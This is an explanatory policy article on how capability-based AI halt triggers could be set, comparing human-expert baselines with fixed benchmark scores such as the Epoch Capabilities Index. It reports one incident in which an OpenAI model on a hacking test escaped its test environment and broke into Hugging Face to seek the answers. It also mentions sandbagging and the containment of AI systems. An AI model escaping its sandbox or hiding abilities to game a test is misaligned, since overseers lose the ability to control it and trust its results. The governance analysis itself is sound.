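# Human-expert baselines and fixed scores as reference points for AI halt triggers

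## How a capability-based halt trigger works

An AI halt trigger is a rule that stops or suspends further training or development after a specified finding about an AI model. In a capability-based trigger, the finding concerns what the model can do, such as breaking into a guarded computer network or running a research project alone. Proponents want development to continue until a model shows a dangerous ability, rather than stop on a date chosen in advance.

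Anyone who drafts a halt trigger has to set the level of ability that activates it, and the two main reference points are a human-expert baseline and a fixed score. A human-expert baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of skilled people on the same tasks as the model, as in a rule that stops training once a model "matches professional security testers." A fixed score is a number on a named test, such as "124 of 200 tasks solved," that is written into the rule and does not depend on how people perform when the model is tested.

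### The five parts

A trigger has five parts: the capability, the test, the reference point, the decision rule and the consequence. If the drafters leave one out, whoever applies the rule will have to supply it, probably during a dispute. In a hypothetical case that illustrates each part, several states worry about models that can break into company networks without human help, so they agree to stop any developer whose model can do this.

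A capability-based halt trigger begins with a written description of the capability, such as a model taking over the administrator's account of a mid-sized company's network, starting from an outside connection and with no person steering it. This wording excludes a model that writes excellent attack code but needs a person to run it.

The test makes those words measurable. The states build 200 simulated networks, keep them secret, and count a network as solved when the model reaches the administrator's account within a time limit. They also have to specify the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. The same model might solve 60 networks with a single attempt and no tools, and 130 with ten attempts and good tools.

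The states compare the model's result with a reference point. For a human-expert baseline, they recruit 40 penetration testers, people companies hire to attack their systems. Each tester gets 20 of the networks, chosen at random, and has one working day for each. On average, the testers solve 62 percent.

The decision rule specifies which scores trigger a halt. Many different rules could be described as "matching human experts". The phrase could refer to the average tester, the best of the forty, or a team of them working together. The rule also has to account for chance. If the testers' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error of their average is 15/√40, or about 2.4 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 57 to 67 percent. A model that solves 64 percent beats the average but falls inside the interval. The states could treat that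 as a match, wait until a model clears 67 percent, or, if they fear a missed danger more than a false alarm, stop development at 57.

The last part of the trigger is the consequence, which sets out what stops, for whom, and until when. In this case, the developer stops training the model and any larger one until an inspectorate accepts the developer's safeguards.

A fixed score can replace the testers while the capability, the test and the consequence stay the same. The reference point is then a number written into the agreement, 124 of the 200 networks, and nobody has to recruit experts. The decision rule is simpler, but someone still has to decide which run counts if the model solves 121 networks on Monday and 127 on Tuesday. If the states want the 200 networks to represent company networks in general, a score of 124 also has its own sampling error of nearly 7 percentage points either way.

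### Where the two forms meet

The example's fixed score, 124 of 200, was set to match the testers' average of 62 percent. Real drafters could easily do the same, choosing a fixed score because experts once achieved it, and after a few years the text of the rule would not show where the number came from. A human-expert baseline also becomes a number as soon as somebody measures it.

With a human-expert baseline, development stops when the model's score equals or exceeds the experts' most recently measured average. With a fixed score, it stops when the model's score equals or exceeds a set number. If the drafters set that number at the experts' first result, both rules stop development at the same score until somebody measures the experts again. Suppose that two years later a new group of testers, with better tools, solves 150 networks. A model that solves 130 then meets the fixed-score trigger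 but falls well short of the human-expert one.

A dated baseline is an intermediate form that ties the human reference point to a stated year, such as researchers' productivity in 2024. On an unchanged test, it works like a fixed score, except that everyone knows what the number stands for. The choice between the forms is therefore about who may change the number and when. A fixed score changes when the parties amend the rule, while an undated human baseline can change whenever a new group of experts takes the test, without a vote.

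Another model can also serve as the reference point, instead of a human expert or a fixed score. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after US officials found capabilities similar to those behind earlier restrictions on Anthropic's models. The officials were restricting release, not training, so this wasn't a halt trigger, but a halt trigger could use the same kind of comparison.

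### What the proposals say about the level

The best-known proposals describe in detail what happens after a halt is triggered, but give little detail about the capability level that triggers it. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, September 2023) describes a scheme for the companies that build the most capable models. Developers or outside auditors test each model for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a set of these tests, its developer stops training it, keeps it off the market, stops work on similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and holds back related research. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models. The developers then study the capability, add safeguards, and resume only once they reach "certain safety thresholds". The paper offers four versions of the scheme, which differ in what would make a company comply: public pressure,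 an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, or the law.

The reference point and the decision rule both depend on how "fails" is defined. Alaga and Schuett called the danger threshold one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme, and said that setting it was outside the scope of their paper. They did name two opposing considerations. Pausing is so intrusive that the threshold should be very high, but the scheme fails at its purpose if a dangerous model falls below it. In the invented network case, concern about needless pauses favors a threshold of 67 percent, while concern about missed dangers favors 57 percent. They also cited a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom agreed that AI labs should pause development on detecting "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but the survey statement didn't give a number for that threshold.

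Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, extended the idea from companies to states. Their Conditional AI Safety Treaty would set a threshold for the computing power used to train a model. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models, would choose the threshold and revise it. The institutes or other public bodies would examine each model above the threshold during development, with access to some or all of its inner workings. If the institutes determined that a model posed "unacceptable risk", the member states would have to ensure that its development paused.

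The treaty proposal specifies no capability, test or score for that finding, so the reference point is in effect the institutes' judgement. The burden of proof falls more on the developer, because the institutes must be convinced that a model does not pose such a risk. They may demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays below a stated level.

A panel that may weigh any evidence does not depend on one flawed test. This is useful because Scholefield and colleagues describe model testing as an immature science in which changing the prompt can shift the results a good deal, and they quote the UK's institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. But the word "unacceptable" gives two institutes no way to settle a disagreement, and they say that to be effective, the treaty would need both the United States and China. Other proposals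 in their review give exact figures for computing power but describe capability loosely. The campaign group PauseAI, for instance, would include models with capabilities "expected to exceed GPT-4", which also uses a model as the reference point.

### Who should set the level, and what for

If the drafters of these schemes don't set the level themselves, it matters who does. In the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how strongly they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published the survey as *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*.

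The respondents firmly rejected thresholds that AI companies set alone (−1.43). They also disliked thresholds that governments set alone, though less strongly (−0.42), and were neutral about thresholds the two set together (−0.03). They favoured a panel that also included academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). This preference reflects a worry about conflicts of interest. Respondents' agreement that such conflicts can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54, the second-highest figure in the survey.

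Respondents' views on what triggers should be used for depended on a distinction that Schuett and colleagues drew between two terms. A "capability threshold" pairs a level of ability with the safeguards adequate for it, while a "red line" marks an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Respondents saw capability thresholds mainly as a signal for more safeguards (1.21). They only mildly supported using them to decide whether development should pause (0.50), and this statement divided them more than almost any other. Support for using red lines this way was higher (0.93). The gap was smaller when respondents considered a company that passes a capability threshold and cannot put adequate safeguards in place, as they agreed that it should pause (0.83).

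None of the 98 statements asked respondents to choose between a human-expert baseline and a fixed score. The closest evidence is modest support (0.62) for expressing thresholds as numbers, either exact or as a range, though 32 percent neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share in the survey. Yet the most popular statement (1.56) was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, which is hard to do without something countable. Respondents also gave modest support (0.61) to basing capability thresholds on human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model than without it. The survey paper acknowledges that respondents were never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and that the questions may have led them to assume so.

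### The position in late 2026

Companies already have something like a trigger in their policies. Schuett and colleagues list Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as developers that use capability thresholds to assess whether to pause. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, also involve thresholds but don't specify which type. These undertakings are voluntary and set no common level for states to enforce.

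Pressure for a shared approach grew in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories feared that AI systems that automate AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that work, but did not name a capability, test or level. In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, called the term "pacing" vague and proposed an if-then version. It recommended specifying which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds by careful analysis. If a developer crossed a threshold, incentives would be used to shift its resources toward safety work or toward spreading existing AI, which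 is a milder response than a halt.

IFP also argued that a concrete threshold, whatever it measures, might allow a compromise, because some of the disagreement over slowing down comes from different forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Someone who expects that no model will ever reach the threshold gives up little by agreeing to it. The argument works only if the threshold is specific enough for both sides to forecast whether models will reach it.

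Governments have not come close to that. When the UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, the United States rejected international controls while China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). At the same meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Six days later, President Trump and leading technology executives signed an accord at the White House. None of the voluntary steps described in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) depends on what a model can do. The steps are internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports.

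The Paris Call of 9 November comes closer to a trigger. Nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, but the United States and China did not (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The developers among the signatories committed to mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training, but the text does not say when to use them. It sets no common risk limit, and the signatories still have to establish the shared framework for evaluating models. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the document lacks teeth.

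Two weeks later, in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, under independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation means agreeing on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). "Baselines" here most likely means minimum requirements, not human performance levels. He suggested that states could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Even with a testing regime, negotiators would still have to agree on the test result at which development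 stops.

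## The case for using human experts as the reference point

Few people know how to produce a biological weapon or disable a power grid from a distance. Supporters of a human-expert baseline argue that this scarcity prevents many disasters, so development should stop when a model can do the work of one of those experts. Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sets out the argument in detail. Karnofsky wrote that only a small share of the population has the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon, and fewer still would want to. If a model could do the expert's part, anyone able to use it "would effectively have access to an expert adviser".

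A human expert can advise only a few people at a time, but a developer can run many copies of a model. Running many copies could have the largest effect in AI research. Karnofsky estimated that the top teams each had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers, and that a model able to replace them could equal hiring hundreds of thousands more.

Drafters can also judge how much harm a capability could do by looking at what people with that skill have already done. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack relied largely on two hacking tools and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Drafters can ask what would happen if many more groups could build such tools. A test score helps with this kind of judgment only after someone links it to what people at that level have done.

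However, a would-be attacker needs materials and equipment as well as skill. Karnofsky accepted that tight controls on things like DNA synthesis might keep the risk down even if expert advice became freely available.

Supporters can add that a human comparison lasts longer than any single test. METR's *AGI*, a background paper from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes a 1997 definition of artificial general intelligence as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain, and people still define the term by human comparison. By contrast, METR's best-known test, which measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, was saturated by July 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Leading models scored too high for the test to distinguish between them, so a rule that named a score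 on it would already need rewriting. But the 1997 wording may have lasted partly because nobody had to enforce it, and an enforceable version would still need a test.

The third argument is that politicians and the public can understand a human comparison. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, written to help policymakers plan, describes one possible path as AI outperforming expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. This shows that officials expect readers to follow such a comparison, though not that readers all interpret it the same way. Public understanding matters because deciding which catastrophes justify expensive precautions is a value judgment, and Karnofsky wanted the general public to have a say in it. Most voters could more easily form a view on a model that coaches amateurs through making a weapon than on a score of 124 out of 200.

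### Six tripwires and their human comparisons

Karnofsky used the word "tripwire" for an AI capability that could cause a catastrophe and would therefore call for strong, possibly costly safeguards. His tripwires are part of if-then commitments. If a model has the capability, the developer must have the safeguards in place, and must delay deployment or development only if they aren't ready.

He started from threats and worked toward capabilities. Each threat had to be plausible, and hard enough to guard against that developers would need to prepare in advance. He looked for at least a nontrivial chance of damage above $100 billion, or a substantial chance above $10 billion. The capability also had to be one that might emerge fairly soon and that evaluators could design a test for. He mostly kept to abilities that some humans already have, to avoid speculating about AI that can do anything.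 He drew on rough damage estimates and conversations with company teams, the US and UK AI safety institutes and subject experts, and called the result a sketch. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

The first tripwire concerns amateurs who want to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. They have a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses this tripwire when it can advise such a person as effectively as a human expert advising the same amateur could, giving them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a potentially catastrophic weapon.

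The second concerns governments that have weapons programs but lack the best scientists. Recruiting them into a secret project is difficult and risky, and a model could make it unnecessary. The test is whether several moderately resourced state programs, with the model's help, could do at least as well as a well-resourced team of top experts could in 2023.

The third tripwire applies the same reasoning to hacking. A model crosses it by raising a moderately resourced state program to the level of the top intelligence services, counting only what those services can do remotely, without recruited insiders. The fear is that such a program could attack power and water plants on a large scale, or steal classified information and AI models. Karnofsky gave no year for this comparison, so the bar would rise if the top services improved, including through their own use of AI.

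The fourth tripwire, which concerns the discovery of new software flaws, requires more than matching an expert. Defenders already cope with the flaws that human researchers find. The danger is that a model could find many valuable flaws faster than defenders can issue fixes, so the tripwire is a dramatic increase over the rate at which human researchers find them.

For persuasion, the reference point is the cost of professional campaigns. Researchers have already estimated the cost of changing one vote through television advertising or canvassing. A model crosses the fifth tripwire if it makes persuasion dramatically cheaper for the same effect. Karnofsky worried that cheaper persuasion could favor whoever was willing to break the rules on political use, or make it easier to turn money and computing power into political power.

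A model can cross the last tripwire, for AI research and development, in either of two ways. It can do all the work of the main research teams at a top AI company at a similar total cost, counting the human researchers' salaries, benefits and computing. Or it can make AI progress dramatically faster than in 2022–2024, even if it works nothing like a human researcher. The danger is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, leaving little time to prepare safeguards against other threats. Anthropic's research threshold, by contrast, refers to an entry-level researcher.

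The scarcity argument applies best to the first two tripwires. Karnofsky thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for the two hacking tripwires than for some others, partly because defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws.

### Comparing people with and without a model

The companies that build the most capable models use a different comparison for biological weapons. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, reviewed the safety policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found slight variations on one core threshold. A model crosses this threshold by "significantly enabling" people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources.

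An uplift comparison is between people who have the model and people who don't, so no expert has to take part. In a direct comparison, the model and the expert attempt the same tasks, as when researchers give laboratory problems to both models and virologists.

Comparing a model with experts can lead to a different conclusion than measuring its uplift, which is how much it helps beginners. A model might beat experts on written questions about experiments but add little to what a beginner can do, because the beginner can't handle the equipment. Another might make more mistakes than any expert and still supply the one piece of advice a beginner lacked. Uplift is closer to the harm people fear, but it takes longer to measure because evaluators have to recruit beginners and let them attempt the work.

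Karnofsky suggested a study that could measure both uplift and the gap between model and expert advice. Some participants would attempt a safe task that resembles part of weapons production, while a human expert advised them as a future model might. Suppose that 5 percent of beginners succeed with ordinary resources, 20 percent with a model and 40 percent with a human adviser. The model's uplift is 15 percentage points, a fourfold increase in the success rate, which a company might well call significant. But beginners with the model succeed half as often as those with the human adviser, so the model has not matched an expert in the sense of the first tripwire. An uplift trigger could therefore stop development well before a rule based on expert advice did.

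An uplift result also depends on what the group without the model is allowed to use. In May 2025, Anthropic's policy compared full access to its model with the online resources of 2023, for people with funding and up to a year to work. OpenAI used the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Amazon used other publicly available research and tools. If the comparison group can use whatever is public at the time, a series of small improvements may never trigger the rule. For example, beginners' success rate could rise from 5 to 20 percent over five new models, three percentage points at a time, without any model showing much uplift over the one before. Fixing the baseline to a particular year prevents this. The Frontier Model Forum left the choice open, but warned that a fixed year may be too inflexible in the long run because the surrounding risks change too.

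It also left open how much uplift counts as "significant", and acknowledged that this makes companies' results harder to compare. It noted that information alone may not be enough to create a weapon, since an attacker still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials, so it recommended using the threshold mainly to decide on further risk assessments or safeguards. To turn the threshold into a halt trigger, drafters would have to add a minimum amount of uplift, a comparison group and a rule for stopping.

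### The pause level in Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, uses a much broader human comparison. In its Plan A, which the group recommends, the United States and China slow AI development under a verified agreement. They advance slowly for several years, then stop making models more capable in the mid-2030s, when the models reach "top-expert-dominating AI". Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this means an AI exactly as good as a top human expert at basically every profession. The halt applies only to capability, so companies can still run more copies. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

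The group had already defined the term in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model it released about six months before the plan. There, such an AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A footnote makes this more exact:

- The AI could fully automate 95 percent of the remote-work jobs in the United States, if someone brought it into the present day and gave it a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.
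- It doesn't have to do all of those jobs at once, but it must be able to do any 10 percent of them using no more than half of the country's AI-relevant computing power.

The definition therefore covers the tasks of remote workers and leaves out physical work. Its cost limit is an amount of computing and isn't compared to wages. If computing needs grew in proportion to the number of jobs, doing all of them at once would take about five times the AI computing power in the United States. A model could meet the definition and still be far too expensive to replace most of the workforce.

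The definition is less clear about which experts it covers. The main text refers to top human experts, but the footnote refers to automating jobs, and people of ordinary ability hold most jobs. A model that did those jobs as well as the people who now hold them might satisfy the footnote without matching the best person in any field. The same document's definition of superintelligence avoids this problem by stating how far the work must surpass that of the best humans.

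One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that the word "virtually" needs a working definition. The 95 percent figure is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't give inspectors a practical test. They couldn't realistically give a model to a large company for three months to see whether most remote jobs disappeared, so they would have to estimate the result from smaller tests and agree on which jobs those tests represented.

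The choice of level has more to do with control than with the scarcity of skilled people. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text but was giving his own opinion, argued that AIs at the level of top human geniuses would still be similar enough to current models that today's imperfect methods of alignment (making an AI's goals match what people intend) might work. If those methods failed, he argued, people could still contain the AIs in heavily guarded data centers, though he didn't expect this to hold a superintelligence. AIs at this level could also help with alignment research, for which the plan allows about ten years.

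Plan A's level is therefore a poor substitute for the narrower tripwires. A model could become an excellent adviser on biological weapons long before it matched top experts in every other profession, and a rule that applied only at the broader match would miss that danger. The plan deals with earlier risks in other ways, including by banning rapid, automated AI research and giving the public access to the records of data centers where companies train models.

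### Flexible wording and unclear lines

Company policies mostly describe thresholds in words. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, says this is because the science is young. It says that it is still unclear which combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed the biosafety threshold, and that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle the matter, so companies should weigh several kinds of evidence together. Karnofsky defended the early policies on similar grounds, noting that companies mostly labeled them exploratory or preliminary and that waiting for thorough research could have taken years while models kept improving. A number chosen too early might stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one through, and would be awkward to change.

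One objection is that a flexible line may not constrain a company at all. If the company decides for itself what "significant" means, it can keep deciding that its latest model falls short of the line. Outsiders may believe that the model crossed it months ago, and the wording of the rule won't settle the disagreement.

Two of the tripwires already raise this problem. In an incident that 80,000 Hours discussed with Kokotajlo, an OpenAI model taking a very hard hacking test exploited several previously unknown software flaws to get out of its test environment, then broke into another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. That is strong evidence that a model can use such flaws without human direction. But the fourth tripwire concerns a dramatic increase in the rate of discovery, and one incident doesn't establish a rate. For AI research, IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly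 Automated AI R&D* found evidence of rapid progress toward full automation, but said that how much this will speed up AI is less well understood. The tripwire also doesn't specify how large the acceleration must be, compared with 2022–2024, to count as "dramatic".

Karnofsky pointed out that the companies' existing tests were fairly easy, such as answering questions about chemical and biological weapons. A model that fails an easy test is clearly far from the threshold, but passing doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. A vaguely worded threshold gives little guidance on how to build a harder test.

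His answer was to pair each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test evaluators could in principle run within a year or so. For the first tripwire, amateurs would use the model to complete a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. For the third, the kind of hackers who work for moderately resourced states would use the model to attack organizations that had agreed to take part, then report how they got in. For advanced weapons, he cited the Nth Country Experiment, in which a US weapons laboratory asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. Tests that are easier to run can then cover skills a model would need for the limit eval, so that failing them is evidence that it would fail the limit eval too.

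A model that passes a limit eval might still lack the dangerous ability in the real world. Karnofsky argued that developers should assume a strong possibility that it has the ability, because no practical test would remain to show otherwise. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer. It also partly answers the complaint that models may already have crossed some lines. Under an if-then commitment, a crossed line is still useful because the developer must either show that the safeguards are in place or stop. Drafters of an unconditional halt would instead have to choose between stopping at once and setting a higher line.

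The reply works, but it moves the rule partway toward a fixed score, because two states that adopted the first limit eval would have to agree on how many amateurs must succeed, perhaps 20 out of 100. They could still use the human comparison as a standard for designing a new test when the old one was no longer useful.

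## The case for using fixed scores

Two states that agree to use a human-expert baseline still have to turn it into a number before inspectors can apply it. Supporters of fixed scores want the states to set that number at the start, when neither knows whose model will reach it first. Once one company's model is close to the threshold, each government knows which result it prefers and can push for the choice of experts or the interpretation of the evidence that would produce it.

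Company policies show how vague thresholds can be without numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as a pause. This vagueness matters legally in California, where a large developer that violates its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million. Stelling and colleagues noted that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework included a score, a court could at least determine whether the model had reached it.

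A fixed score also avoids arguments about who counts as an expert. In the invented network case, a developer facing a halt could complain that the states had hired mediocre penetration testers, and one that wanted to discredit a pass could complain that the testers were unusually good. If the agreement sets the score at 124 of 200 networks, neither complaint affects the result.

If the developer disputes the score itself, a second team can repeat the test, but it needs proper access to the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ran into this problem. When the model's safeguards flagged a test question, testers got either a refusal or an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some testers tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others included the refusals and substitutions. One tester, Artificial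 Analysis, recorded substitutions on roughly 8 percent of tasks. If a tester counted refusals on 8 percent of tasks as failures, a model able to solve 80 percent could score about 74 percent, just below a halt threshold of 75 percent. A halt rule would therefore need to give inspectors a version of the model without those safeguards.

### Scores that start further testing

In its AGI Readiness Policy of July 2024, Magic, a US company that builds coding models, set a threshold of 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. If a model scored above that when it finished training, Magic would start testing it for dangerous capabilities and adopt planned safeguards before substantial further development or public release. If those fuller tests weren't ready, Magic would halt development until they were, so the threshold was in effect a deadline for having them ready.

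The threshold was close to the best score public models could then reach. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models trail the leaders, lists a score of 48.8 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench problems from April to June 2024. Two years later, Microsoft AI (2026) reported 87.7 percent for its MAI-Thinking-1 model. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because LiveCodeBench's problem set keeps growing and Microsoft used version 6. A rule that names a test but not its version therefore doesn't fully specify the threshold.

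Magic still hasn't released its model. In its September research update, *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic said it planned an updated policy covering deployment conditions and safety requirements during training. The update gives results on private math problems and unseen text but none on LiveCodeBench, so outsiders can't tell from it whether Magic has passed its own threshold. How well outsiders can check a fixed score depends on whether the developer has to publish its results.

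METR's template applies the same idea to several tests, some of general ability and others of skills related to biological weapons, hacking and AI research. The company fills in a maximum score for each test. Fuller testing begins if a model reaches any of these scores, or if the company gives it special training on chemical or biological data. The company must then halt if it can't confirm within four weeks that its security is good enough for the model's capabilities.

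A false alarm first leads to more testing, so the developer can set the scores low. It can also forecast when its models will reach them. Under the template, the developer estimates how much computing power a model would need to exceed each score, and updates an outside auditor every three to six months. With an undated human baseline, it would also have to predict how much the experts will improve.

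### xAI's limits on behavior

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adopted a different kind of number in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. Before deployment, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. It also had to show a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise states to be true.

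These limits apply to what a model does rather than what it can do. A model that could explain how to make a pathogen but refuses 96 percent of restricted queries passes xAI's first limit. Anyone who steals the model and removes the safeguards still has all of its capabilities. The first limit also allows a fair number of failures. If each restricted query had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one. A real model's failures are probably less random, but an attacker can look for wording that works.

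The difference between behavior limits and capability limits also affects how a developer may respond to a bad result. Training a model to refuse hacking questions is a legitimate way to meet a behavior limit. Under a capability limit, the same training could hide an ability the model still has, a form of sandbagging. Meeting a behavior limit is therefore a reasonable condition for releasing a model but a poor reason to let training continue, so a halt trigger has to measure the model's best performance.

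### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says that individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks so that a single scale can cover both old and new models. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number at 41.

The index uses a statistical method that educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

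expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50 percent. The benchmark's slope controls how quickly the score rises with ability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. As a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

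Epoch AI estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for values that fit all the recorded scores, rather than setting the difficulties by hand. Suppose that model A scores 80 percent on an easy test and 50 percent on a hard one, while model B takes only the hard test and scores 80 percent. Model A's two scores indicate how much the tests differ in difficulty, so if the tests have equal slopes, the formula predicts that B would score about 94 percent on the easy test.

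Comparisons like this show only how far apart the models are. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs fixed points, much as Celsius uses the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The fit produces a range of plausible values for every other model. Epoch AI reports their average and a 90 percent credible interval, which has a 90 percent probability of containing the model's ability if the statistical model is right. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The intervals for the leading models generally extended about 3 points either way.

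The index is less fixed than a score on one test. Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift slightly when new results come in, even if nobody has retested that model, and that Epoch may revisit the index's two fixed points. In June 2026, ProPakistani, a Pakistani news site, reported index scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, they were 162.5 and 161.7. Fable 5 would have been below a treaty line of 162 in June but above it by September.

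Drafters could prevent this by freezing the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes on the day they sign, then estimating only the ability of each new model. They would still need a procedure for adding harder tests, because Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10 and 90 percent. A model that scored above 90 percent on nearly every test would get no index value.

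The rule also has to specify whose index counts. According to a page of online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic runs its own version with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Epoch AI's code is public, so the calculation is easy to repeat. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and its safety researchers worked on it. Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product, but a rival government might still object to Google DeepMind's involvement.

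### Forecasting when a halt would begin

Suppose the best index score stood at 174 in November 2026, and two states agreed that month to stop development at 188. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. At that rate, the remaining 14 points would take about a year, and the halt would begin in November 2027. An error of 3 points in the starting score would move that date by 3/14 of a year, or about 11 weeks.

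The choice of starting point could matter more. Epoch AI's trend line gives 168 for November 12, 2026, with a 90 percent prediction interval from about 164.5 to 174, so a score of 174 would be at the top of the expected range. Later models will reach 188 after about 17 months, in the spring of 2028, if they return to the old line, but after a little over eight months if 174 marks the start of a faster trend of, say, 20 points a year.

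Trends can also break. Before reasoning models, the best score was rising by only about 6 points a year. Epoch AI's trend line for those earlier models stood at nearly 133 in September 2024 and would have reached about 144 by June 2026 at the same rate. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored more than 18 points above that projection. A forecast date for a halt is therefore a rough estimate and should be updated often.

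Even a rough estimate of when a model will reach a fixed score is useful, because it gives the developer time to prepare safeguards and governments time to hire inspectors. It also helps with the compromise that IFP proposed between people with different forecasts, who can predict when a model will score 188 more easily than when one "matches top experts".

The states must still decide how to treat the margin of error. If a halt begins when a model's estimated score reaches 188, a model at 186 may continue even though its true ability could be above 188. A cautious rule could require a halt as soon as the upper end of the interval reaches 188, which would happen at an estimate of about 185. A rule that required strong proof would trigger a halt only when the lower end reaches 188, at an estimate of about 191. On the old trend, that halt would come about 22 weeks later than under the cautious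 rule.

### An index for adjusting computing limits

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes a use for an index of this kind. The group wrote it in about a week, in response to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, and called its ideas tentative. One option would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to run existing models for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies would also have to publish the results of the safety research and most of its code.

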